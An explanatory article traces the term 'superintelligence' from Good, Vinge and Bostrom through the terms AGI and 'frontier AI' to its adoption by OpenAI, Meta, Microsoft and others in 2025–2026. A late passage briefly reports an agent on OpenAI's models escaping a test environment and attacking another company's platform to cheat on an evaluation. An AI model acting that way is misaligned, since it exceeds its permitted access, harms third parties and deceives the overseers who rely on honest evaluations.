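# Superintelligence as a Company Goal in 2025 and the October 2025 Call to Prohibit It

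## What "superintelligence" and "frontier AI" meant before 2025

Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Mathematicians, philosophers and novelists had discussed the idea for decades before several large AI companies declared it their goal in 2025 and began putting the word in the names of their laboratories. On 22 October that year, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that has campaigned on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for prohibiting its development.

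By then, officials in London and Washington, along with many AI safety organisations, spoke of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and increasingly of "security". "Superintelligence" and "frontier AI" can refer to the same companies and even the same research, but "superintelligence" describes a level of ability, whenever it may appear, rather than a model's rank among its contemporaries.

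### From the ultraintelligent machine to superintelligence

The idea entered the technical literature through the British mathematician I. J. Good. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that only matched the best mathematician and the best diplomat would not meet this definition, nor would one that far surpassed every mathematician but argued less well than an average diplomat.

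Good then pointed out that designing machines is one of these intellectual activities. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". People now usually call this loop recursive self-improvement. The definition implies only the first step. Much of the later argument about superintelligence is about how many more steps would follow and whether each would be easier or harder than the last.

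Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He added the condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but said little about what would happen if it were not.

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, thought this was the part that mattered. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, quotes Good's definition and then uses a looser one. Vinge's "Singularity" begins when entities with greater than human intelligence start to drive progress, and he did not say how much greater. He allowed that this intelligence could come from sources other than a computer alone, such as networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biological improvements to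 the human brain.

He also distinguished between weak and strong superhumanity. A "weakly" superhuman mind is like a human one but runs very much faster, while a strongly superhuman mind would be different in kind. He could say little about what that difference would be, but illustrated it with a dog's mind, which might still never arrive at a human insight even if it were sped up to live through a thousand years. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence considered only the weak sort.

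The current meaning of "superintelligence" comes mostly from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. His definition left open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. It excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do much worse than one person in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

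All three men predicted when superintelligence would arrive. Good thought it more probable than not that his machine would be built in the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Bostrom argued for the first third of the twenty-first century, based on estimates of the brain's processing power. His low figure was about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, which the roboticist Hans Moravec had scaled up from the retina. His high figure, about 10<sup>17</sup>, came from his own calculation using neurons, synapses and firing rates. If computing power doubled every twelve to eighteen months, the best supercomputers would reach those speeds between 2004 and 2024, and Bostrom expected the software to follow.

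Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) brought the word to a general audience. In the book, he defined a superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". The comparison was now with humans rather than the best human brains, but the margin was still large. Most of the book is about how to control such a system so that it doesn't pursue goals that harm people, and why they would have to solve that problem before building it. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reports that he liked to compare gorillas with people. Both are primates, but people dominate the planet and gorillas are close to extinction. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping advanced AI safe.

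"Superintelligence" had at least three thresholds before any company adopted the word, and none of the three came with a test. A system slightly better than the most capable people at everything would meet Vinge's threshold but not Good's. Bostrom's two definitions are closer to Good's, though the qualifiers "practically" and "virtually" allow for a few fields in which a system does not surpass people.

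### Artificial general intelligence

Until 2025, the companies mostly used the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for AGI either. The definition that matters most in practice is in the 2018 charter of OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

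This is a lower bar than Bostrom's in scope and performance. The machine has to outperform humans at only most of the work that people would pay for, and it doesn't have to beat the best humans or win by a wide margin. But the charter also requires autonomy, which Bostrom's definitions do not mention. A machine that answered any scientific question better than every living scientist, but did nothing until asked, might well be a superintelligence by Bostrom's measure and fall short of AGI by OpenAI's.

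OpenAI did not define AGI consistently, so the line between AGI and superintelligence was never sharp, even within one company. *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is close to Vinge's threshold for the Singularity. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, came to regret the term because it stressed generality above everything else. He said GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was already general by that standard, but nobody at OpenAI felt comfortable calling it AGI because they also wanted human-level competence.

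### Science fiction, transhumanism and policy advice

A civil servant who wrote "superintelligence" in a briefing around 2020 would have been using a term with ties to science fiction. Good had advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer kills most of the crew. Vinge was a novelist, and his 1993 paper argued that science fiction writers had been the first to feel the Singularity coming, as an "opaque wall across the future" beyond which they could no longer write plausible stories. He referred readers to Greg Bear's fiction for an account of how quickly things might change, and took his precedent for a ban on thinking machines from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. He thought real bans would be useless because forbidding such an advance "merely assures that someone else will get them first", an argument that opponents of a prohibition were still making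 in 2025.

Superintelligence was also associated with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to move past their biological limits, for example by living much longer or enlarging their own minds. Vinge's routes to superintelligence through interfaces and biology fit that programme, and he recommended more work on them under the name "intelligence amplification". Vinge pictured a future full of benevolent machine gods and admitted that he might wish to become one. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, the year his first definition of superintelligence appeared in print. A reader could accept Bostrom's whole argument about control without being interested in transhumanism, but both sets of ideas came from the same few people.

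How much this influenced governments is hard to document. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people who work on AI risk exchange drafts, offers advice for those who brief officials and other non-specialists. It ranks "superintelligence" among the worst of six candidate terms because it "sounds to many people like sci-fi". AGI has some of the same trouble, and some critics regard that term as marketing by AI developers. The post also warns that "superintelligence" would divide people who work on AI ethics, many of whom object to attention going to future systems while present ones do damage. One specialist who commented on a draft felt that words like AGI suggest a point at which risk jumps from tolerable to catastrophic, when there may be no such point.

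This evidence is one author's expectation and the remarks of a few colleagues, not a survey. It shows what advisers were telling one another to avoid. When officials explained their chosen words, they never mentioned science fiction. If they disliked "superintelligence", the comparison with humans was probably not the reason. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, cites a finding by Krafft and colleagues that policymakers were more likely than AI researchers to define AI by human-like performance, while researchers preferred definitions based on technical function.

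### The turn to "frontier AI" in 2023

Two public letters came first. On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, signed it, as did Elon Musk and many thousands of others. The heads of the leading laboratories did not. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. The statement did not call for a halt to any work, which must have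 made it easier for a chief executive to sign. Neither letter used superintelligence as a threshold. The March letter set its threshold at GPT-4, an existing product, and the May statement did not set one.

"Frontier AI" became the common term in the summer of 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published that July, applied it to some foundation models, which are models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. It counted a foundation model as frontier AI if the model could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety and global security". Its examples were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out cyberattacks on a catastrophic scale, and evading human control through deception. Several of the paper's 24 authors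 worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and others came from universities and think tanks.

This first definition covers models that might have dangerous capabilities, regardless of how they rank against other models, because many of the precautions Anderljung and colleagues proposed have to begin before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They judged that the models then on sale did not yet appear to have dangerous capabilities, but advised regulators to assume that the next generation could. They also admitted that the definition was too imprecise for regulation, and suggested that a very large amount of computing power in training might serve as a first way to identify these models.

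Within weeks, on 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry body to promote safety research and share good practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) gives the four companies' simpler definition of frontier models as large models that can handle many kinds of task and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". This definition no longer mentions danger. Taken literally, it also excludes every existing model, since none can exceed the most advanced ones, but the Forum wanted members that "develop and deploy" frontier models. Presumably the founders meant models that exceed earlier ones when they first appear.

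The UK government was the first to build an institution around the word "frontier". Earlier in 2023 it had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, a team of researchers inside the technology ministry, and on 7 September it renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) explained the change in a progress report that day, saying that systems may add to cyber and biological threats as they get better at writing software or modelling biology, and that somebody other than the companies has to test for this. In the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a written statement of 19 September, ministers said the name acknowledged the team's work on systems that could pose "significant risks to public safety and global security". Anderljung and colleagues had used the same phrase two months earlier, with "severe" instead of "significant".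 The ministers seem to have borrowed it, though they cited nobody.

The Taskforce's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, had used very different language in a newspaper essay that spring, when he called on governments to slow the race to "God-like AI". The official reasons for his team's new name don't include that phrase or anything like it.

Officials needed a definition of frontier AI that delegations from many countries could accept at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the event, defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The words "match or" extended the Forum's definition to existing models, so the paper could name the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, the chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google,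 as examples. It left out powerful systems with a narrow purpose, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

In four months, "frontier" had gone from meaning a class of dangerous models that perhaps did not exist yet to meaning a class of leading products that anyone could try in a browser. The second meaning lasted, and it is useful to officials. Frontier AI in this sense always exists, since some model is always the best. A minister who funds tests of it makes no prediction about machines that outthink people, and so cannot be embarrassed if such machines fail to arrive. Good's forecast for the twentieth century illustrates the risk of making such a prediction. The government's paper did mention in passing that many leading researchers and companies aim to build AI whose general capabilities exceed those of humans, but it did not adopt a word for such AI.

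A relative term also stays current as technology improves, while fixed technical thresholds tend to become outdated. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* describes the US export controls of the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to revise the figure six times in a decade, and the controls still became less effective.

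Defining "frontier" by rank also has problems, however. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* notes that a model leaves the frontier when a better one appears but remains just as dangerous. By then, rivals may have copied it, and more people can get hold of it. Such a model would still count as frontier AI under the definition of Anderljung and colleagues. The post also observes that the industry had converged on "frontier", so people who used the term might seem friendlier to the companies than they were. The word has positive associations in Washington, where it recalls John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier", though one of the author's contacts associated it with colonial expansion. Campaigners who want to stop AI development at a certain level of capability also need a term for that level, which "frontier AI" does not provide. A ban on frontier AI would cover products that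 very many people already use, and once those were removed, the next best models would become the frontier.

### From "safety" to "security"

After the Bletchley summit, the Taskforce became the UK's AI Safety Institute, and the US Department of Commerce set up an institute of the same name. Both had dropped "safety" from their names by mid-2025.

The British change came on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the body would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work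 "won't change", though the same press release introduced a new criminal misuse team. Hogarth, by now the institute's chair, said security had been the focus from the start. The membership of the Taskforce's first advisory board in 2023 gives his claim fair support, since it included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) gave a longer explanation in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He wrote that the institute's name matched what the public expects of such a body, but he described its work as covering more than criminals and hostile states. Citing the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, he told Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain must not ignore this.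 The letter thus raised the older concern about controlling AI, though it did not use the word "superintelligence".

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he justified the change by saying that officials had for too long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI was to be the industry's main point of contact in government, write voluntary standards, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology by other countries. It would continue to test models, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity,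 and chemical weapons".

A body that focuses on what is "demonstrable" has little reason to discuss superintelligence, whatever its staff may think about it. An evaluator can show that a model on sale today helps with a cyberattack, but nobody can show in the same way what a machine that does not yet exist would do. In an opinion piece a month after the announcement, Carvao (2025) read the new name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition with other countries. Lutnick's words support most of that reading, although the testing for weapons risks continued, as did the agreements with developers that make it possible.

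In explaining their decisions, both governments distanced their institutes from disputes over speech. Neither gave a reason related to how advanced AI might become. But the renamed UK institute, AISI, kept "frontier AI" as its working term, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls it plausible that the current trend will lead, in the coming years, to capabilities widely acknowledged as AGI.

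## How AI companies adopted the word in 2025

OpenAI used "superintelligence" in public before Britain put "frontier" in the name of its AI taskforce. On 22 May 2023 the company posted *Governance of superintelligence*, by Sam Altman, its chief executive, Greg Brockman, its president, and Sutskever. They defined superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They made this comparison although Bostrom had ruled out corporations as superintelligences.

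The founders wanted the leading developers to coordinate, perhaps by joining a project run by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. Above some threshold of capability or computing power, an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could develop systems below that threshold without licences or audits. The founders considered the risks of the systems then on sale comparable to those of other internet technologies, so the new rules would not have applied to ChatGPT.

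They also said they meant to go ahead because they expected superintelligence to lead to a much better world and thought that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might fail anyway. Brockman used the word at a Goldman Sachs conference the same month. Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward 'superintelligence'* (2023) quotes him urging the audience to think about "what we call super intelligence".

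### Superalignment and Safe Superintelligence

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on the problem, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They described the plan in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The usual methods relied on people supervising a system's answers, and Leike and Sutskever expected this to fail once the system was much smarter than its supervisors. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. They would test their methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected them.

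They gave themselves four years, and OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had already secured. In a footnote, they wrote that they had chosen "superintelligence rather than AGI to stress a much higher capability level". They were unsure how fast the technology would develop and preferred to prepare for the harder case. At this stage, OpenAI used the word for a safety problem that it said could lead to human extinction.

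The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote at the time that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in TIME). About half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the promised computing power. One said that nobody had made clear how to count the 20%, which could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year.

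Sutskever announced his next company, Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), on 19 June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. They called superintelligence "our mission, our name" and their whole product plan, according to Hetzner (2024). Sutskever promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" in a post that Quartz quoted. The company had offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv but no product for sale.

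### Altman's two essays

In *Reflections*, an essay published on his personal blog on 5 January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim beyond that, "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word". The next day, VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins 2025 with massive hype for AGI, superintelligence* (2025) defined superintelligence as AI even smarter than AGI.

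Altman didn't explain what he meant by the true sense of superintelligence. Most of the essay is about ChatGPT's growth and the weekend in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired him, and superintelligence comes up only near the end. He said it would speed up scientific discovery and so increase prosperity. He conceded that this "sounds like science fiction right now" and said OpenAI was used to that. Advisers had been warning one another about the same association with science fiction.

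Altman announced no new team, and OpenAI kept its formal mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. TIME noted that the company had previously stressed that its mission was AGI, not superintelligence, and suggested that this might have changed. The shift was smaller than it looked, because Altman had been talking about both AGI and superintelligence for some time. He had written that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. In December 2024 he guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", and that a long period of progress would separate it from superintelligence. Around the time of the essay, he also told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term".

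Altman went further five months later in *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. Near the end, he wrote that OpenAI was now many things, but "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". *Reflections* mentions AGI four times and superintelligence twice, while *The Gentle Singularity* mentions AGI once, in parentheses, and superintelligence five times.

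The title refers to Vinge's Singularity, but Altman did not describe a point beyond which the future cannot be foreseen. He expected each new wonder to become routine, and people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. He forecast that systems would work out novel insights in 2026 and that robots might do useful tasks in the physical world in 2027. He called the use of AI tools in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but noted that this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help.

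Altman's recommendations had also changed since 2023. He still wanted to solve alignment first, but his next priority was to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He asked for a public conversation about the limits within which people could use it, but did not repeat his earlier call for an international inspectorate similar to the one for nuclear technology.

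In *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, OpenAI still called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and said that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to "robustly align and control them".

Altman became much more confident about superintelligence between 2023 and 2025, but his expected date came hardly any closer. In May 2023 he and his co-founders thought it "conceivable" that AI would pass expert level in most fields within ten years, and that July the company said superintelligence could arrive by 2030. In *Ten years* (2025), OpenAI's anniversary post of 11 December, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "almost certain to build superintelligence" within ten more years. Ten years is about 3,650 days, which fits his "few thousand" days. The post ends with OpenAI's old mission, still worded in terms of AGI.

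### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, made the year's largest organisational change under the name "superintelligence". It had previously used the term "AGI". According to Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring*, Meta had three main AI teams before June 2025: Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), its long-standing research laboratory; a products group; and an "AGI Foundations" team for generative AI. The company was also behind its rivals. Its Llama 4 models had fallen short of expectations, critics accused it of publishing misleading test scores for them, and it kept delaying the largest one, Behemoth.

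On 10 June, the day of Altman's second essay, Goldman (2025) reported in *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* that Meta was creating a "superintelligence" laboratory, which Alexandr Wang would head. Wang was co-founder and chief executive of Scale AI, which labels and produces data for training models.

Meta completed the deal within days. *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025) reported on 13 June that it had bought 49% of Scale for that sum. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) adds that the stake carried no votes and valued Scale at more than $29 billion. Only a few of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were to move to Meta. A Meta spokesperson said that the two companies would do more work together on data, and that Wang would join "our superintelligence efforts". The stake gave Meta no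 control over its supplier, so Wang himself must have been a good part of what it was paying for.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) to staff on 30 June in a memo that Fortune obtained and printed in full. "Developing superintelligence is coming into sight," he wrote, and Meta would build towards "personal superintelligence for everyone". MSL included all of the company's "foundations, product, and FAIR teams" and a new laboratory for the next generation of models. The term AGI does not appear in the memo, and Zuckerberg seems to have dropped it even from the name of the AGI Foundations team.

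He did not define superintelligence, and journalists defined it in different ways. Fortune's introduction to the memo described it as AI that performs beyond human level at most cognitive tasks, which is not far above AGI. The magazine's main report that day, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025), noted that the word has no agreed definition, then gave a much more demanding one, close to Bostrom's.

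Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer and the head of MSL. Nat Friedman, an investor and former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, joined as his partner and took charge of AI products and applied research. Zuckerberg listed 11 other recruits. Seven had worked on OpenAI's models, and the rest came from Google, Anthropic and the start-up Sesame. Goldman reported rumours of $100 million pay offers and quoted Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, comparing the departures to someone "breaking into our home". Meta had also tried to buy Sutskever's SSI, which turned it down.

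Much of the work under the new name was work Meta was already doing. In the memo, Zuckerberg promised further versions of Llama 4, the family of models behind an assistant with more than a billion monthly users. The new laboratory's models were to "get to the frontier in the next year or so". That was the only goal in the memo with a date, and Meta would reach it by catching up with its competitors, whether or not anyone was close to superintelligence.

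Zuckerberg took the phrase "personal superintelligence" to the public in a July letter, and the restructuring continued. On 19 August Wang told staff that "superintelligence is coming" and that Meta had to organise around research, product and infrastructure to reach it, according to ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*. He divided MSL into four groups, which DIGITIMES listed with their leaders:

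- TBD Lab, for large language models, under Wang himself
- FAIR, under Robert Fergus
- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman
- MSL Infra, for computing infrastructure, under Aparna Ramani

Shengjia Zhao, one of the recruits from OpenAI, became MSL's chief scientist. Wang dissolved AGI Foundations, which removed "AGI" from the names of Meta's main AI teams. Capital Brief noted that this was, by one count, the company's fourth AI restructuring in six months, which is a reason not to read too much into any single name.

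Zuckerberg also used the word with Meta's shareholders. On an earnings call that summer, he presented AI glasses as "the main way" superintelligence would enter people's daily lives. Goldman (2025), in *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'*, reported that Meta's business was still advertising, which brought in nearly all of its $46.6 billion in quarterly revenue.

### SoftBank, Alibaba, Microsoft and the start-ups

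Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese company SoftBank, told shareholders that superintelligence was the goal before either Altman or Zuckerberg did. At SoftBank's annual meeting in June 2024, he said he was born to realise artificial superintelligence, which he described as 10,000 times smarter than people. At the next year's meeting, he said he wanted SoftBank to become the leading platform provider for it within ten years. SoftBank is mainly a technology investor, and OpenAI is among its largest AI investments, so Son was partly describing what he hoped others would build.

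The Chinese company Alibaba, which sells cloud computing and develops the Qwen models, adopted the term on 24 September 2025. Eddie Wu, its chief executive, told the company's cloud conference in Hangzhou that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was ASI. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. His speech shows that the term had spread beyond American companies that were hiring one another's staff.

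Microsoft followed in November with the MAI Superintelligence Team under Mustafa Suleyman, who spoke of "humanist superintelligence", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*. In January, when Altman was announcing his confidence about AGI, TIME had quoted Suleyman as saying that the uncertainty about reaching AGI on existing hardware made categorical declarations seem "over the top". Suleyman could lead the team without contradicting that remark, since pursuing a goal doesn't require claiming to know when it will be reached, but a sceptic's use of the word shows how ordinary it had become within ten months.

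Smaller companies also adopted the word. Reflection AI, founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, came out of secrecy in March 2025 with the stated aim of building superintelligent autonomous systems, starting with software that writes code. In 2026, Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up led by Salesforce's former chief scientist Richard Socher, used a name that described both its goal and its proposed method.

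### Companies that kept other words

Anthropic mostly used the term "powerful AI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, chose the phrase in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, explaining that he found "AGI" imprecise and too associated with science fiction and hype. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields that could work on its own for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

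The system Amodei described with his plainer term, one that outdoes Nobel laureates in most fields, would easily meet OpenAI's definition of AGI and might meet a loose definition of superintelligence. Goldman listed Anthropic among the companies that had made AGI and superintelligence their central mission. This fairly describes its work, though Anthropic preferred other terms.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, kept using the term "AGI". In an April 2025 post, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, its researchers defined AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks and said it could arrive within the coming years. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, sorts systems by performance and generality and uses "artificial superintelligence" for the top level, a general system that outperforms every human. The company did not name its laboratory or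 its mission after superintelligence.

Both companies were training models as capable as those of the companies that had adopted the word, and in mid-2025 both were well ahead of Meta. Whether a company said "superintelligence" in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how close it was to building it.

### What was new, and who still uses the word

Little about the idea was new in 2025, as the industry's interest in superintelligence predated Altman's January essay by about 20 months. In 2023, OpenAI described superintelligence as something it expected people to build, formed a team around it and mentioned it at a bank's conference. SSI had the word in its name in 2024, and Son had also raised the subject at a shareholders' meeting before 2025.

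Before 2025, the laboratory with "superintelligence" in its name was a small start-up with no product. By the end of the year, two of the world's largest companies had units named after superintelligence, and chief executives in the United States, Japan and China had presented it as a corporate goal. One of those units had thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers. OpenAI had earlier had a team that was supposed to make superintelligence safe. It shut that team down, and its chief executive later described the company itself as researching superintelligence.

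SSI had kept its name but still had no product when the chipmaker Nvidia invested in it in July 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI was valued at $32 billion and had no revenue. SSI said its research was now "worth scaling" and that the money would increase its computing power tenfold within a year. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI had raised a total of $7 billion and suggested that its first product might be near.

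OpenAI still uses both "AGI" and "superintelligence." In April 2026 it published policy proposals for a world with superintelligence. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI found them more concrete than the company's earlier, "floaty" documents. OpenAI's principles from the same year mention AGI only in passing, as TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* points out. The article quotes Altman's 2025 line about digital superintelligence to show how strongly he used to talk about AGI, so its writer evidently saw little difference between the two. But AGI was still in the company's formal mission in June, when Altman and Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, set out OpenAI's plan in *Built for broad benefit* (2026).

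By July Altman was talking as if the forecast had come true. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Days earlier, an agent running on OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company's platform to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed with Altman, saying that the agent was still trying to complete a task people had given it and that OpenAI was able to shut it down.

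On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there were reasons to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". In 2023 they had suggested capping yearly growth in frontier capability. They now proposed a series of thresholds that a laboratory could pass only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

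They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). OpenAI called it the "closest approximation of model IQ". They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they had not said where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that exceeded it.

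## What the companies said they meant by it

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used the term "personal superintelligence" to describe whom the system would serve. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, used "humanist superintelligence" to mean that people would stay in control of it. Neither adjective describes how intelligent the system would be.

"Personal superintelligence" and "humanist superintelligence" could be kinds of superintelligence, or they could be something else, as a toy car is not a kind of car. Which of these is true makes a large difference to how much anyone should worry about them.

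### Personal superintelligence

Zuckerberg published Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short open letter, on 30 July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence was now "in sight", after describing it as "coming into sight" in a memo to staff a month earlier. As evidence, he said Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, though slowly. He gave no examples, and again did not define superintelligence or say how far it would exceed people.

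He was more specific about its uses. He said everyone would have a superintelligence that helped them reach their goals, make things, have adventures, be a better friend and become the person they wanted to be. It would know its user deeply, and people would use it mainly through personal devices, such as glasses that capture what the wearer sees and hears. Much of this is help and company that a patient person of ordinary intelligence could also provide, and helping someone be a better friend does not obviously require a mind that far exceeds every human one.

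Zuckerberg contrasted this with others in the industry who, he wrote, wanted to direct superintelligence "centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". He named nobody, but the wording resembles the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, so OpenAI was probably one of his targets. Yet Altman had also asked for superintelligence to be widely shared, seven weeks earlier. The two men hardly disagreed about who should have it, but they differed more on what it was for. Altman stressed scientific discovery and prosperity, while Zuckerberg thought that what individuals did with it might matter even more.

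The letter also suited Meta's business. Zuckerberg predicted that people would spend less time in productivity software, which Microsoft sells, and more time "creating and connecting", which people do on Meta's social networks. The prediction may be right, but he had a commercial reason to make it even if it was not.

Zuckerberg devoted two sentences to safety. He expected "novel safety concerns", which he did not describe, and said Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Open-sourcing a model, in the loose sense the industry uses, means publishing its trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, compared this with Zuckerberg's statement a year earlier that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would stop a few companies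 from holding all the power. The change was not a complete reversal, since Nolan noted that Zuckerberg had also said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in capabilities might make open release unsafe.

This caution affects how personal the system would be. If Meta published the model's parameters, people with suitable hardware could run their own copies, and Meta could not change or withdraw those copies. If Meta kept the model on its own servers, users would choose their goals and Meta would control everything else, including what the system refused to do and which products it recommended. Zuckerberg's description fits both arrangements. If Meta ran the system itself, one that "knows us deeply" could be worth a lot to its advertising business.

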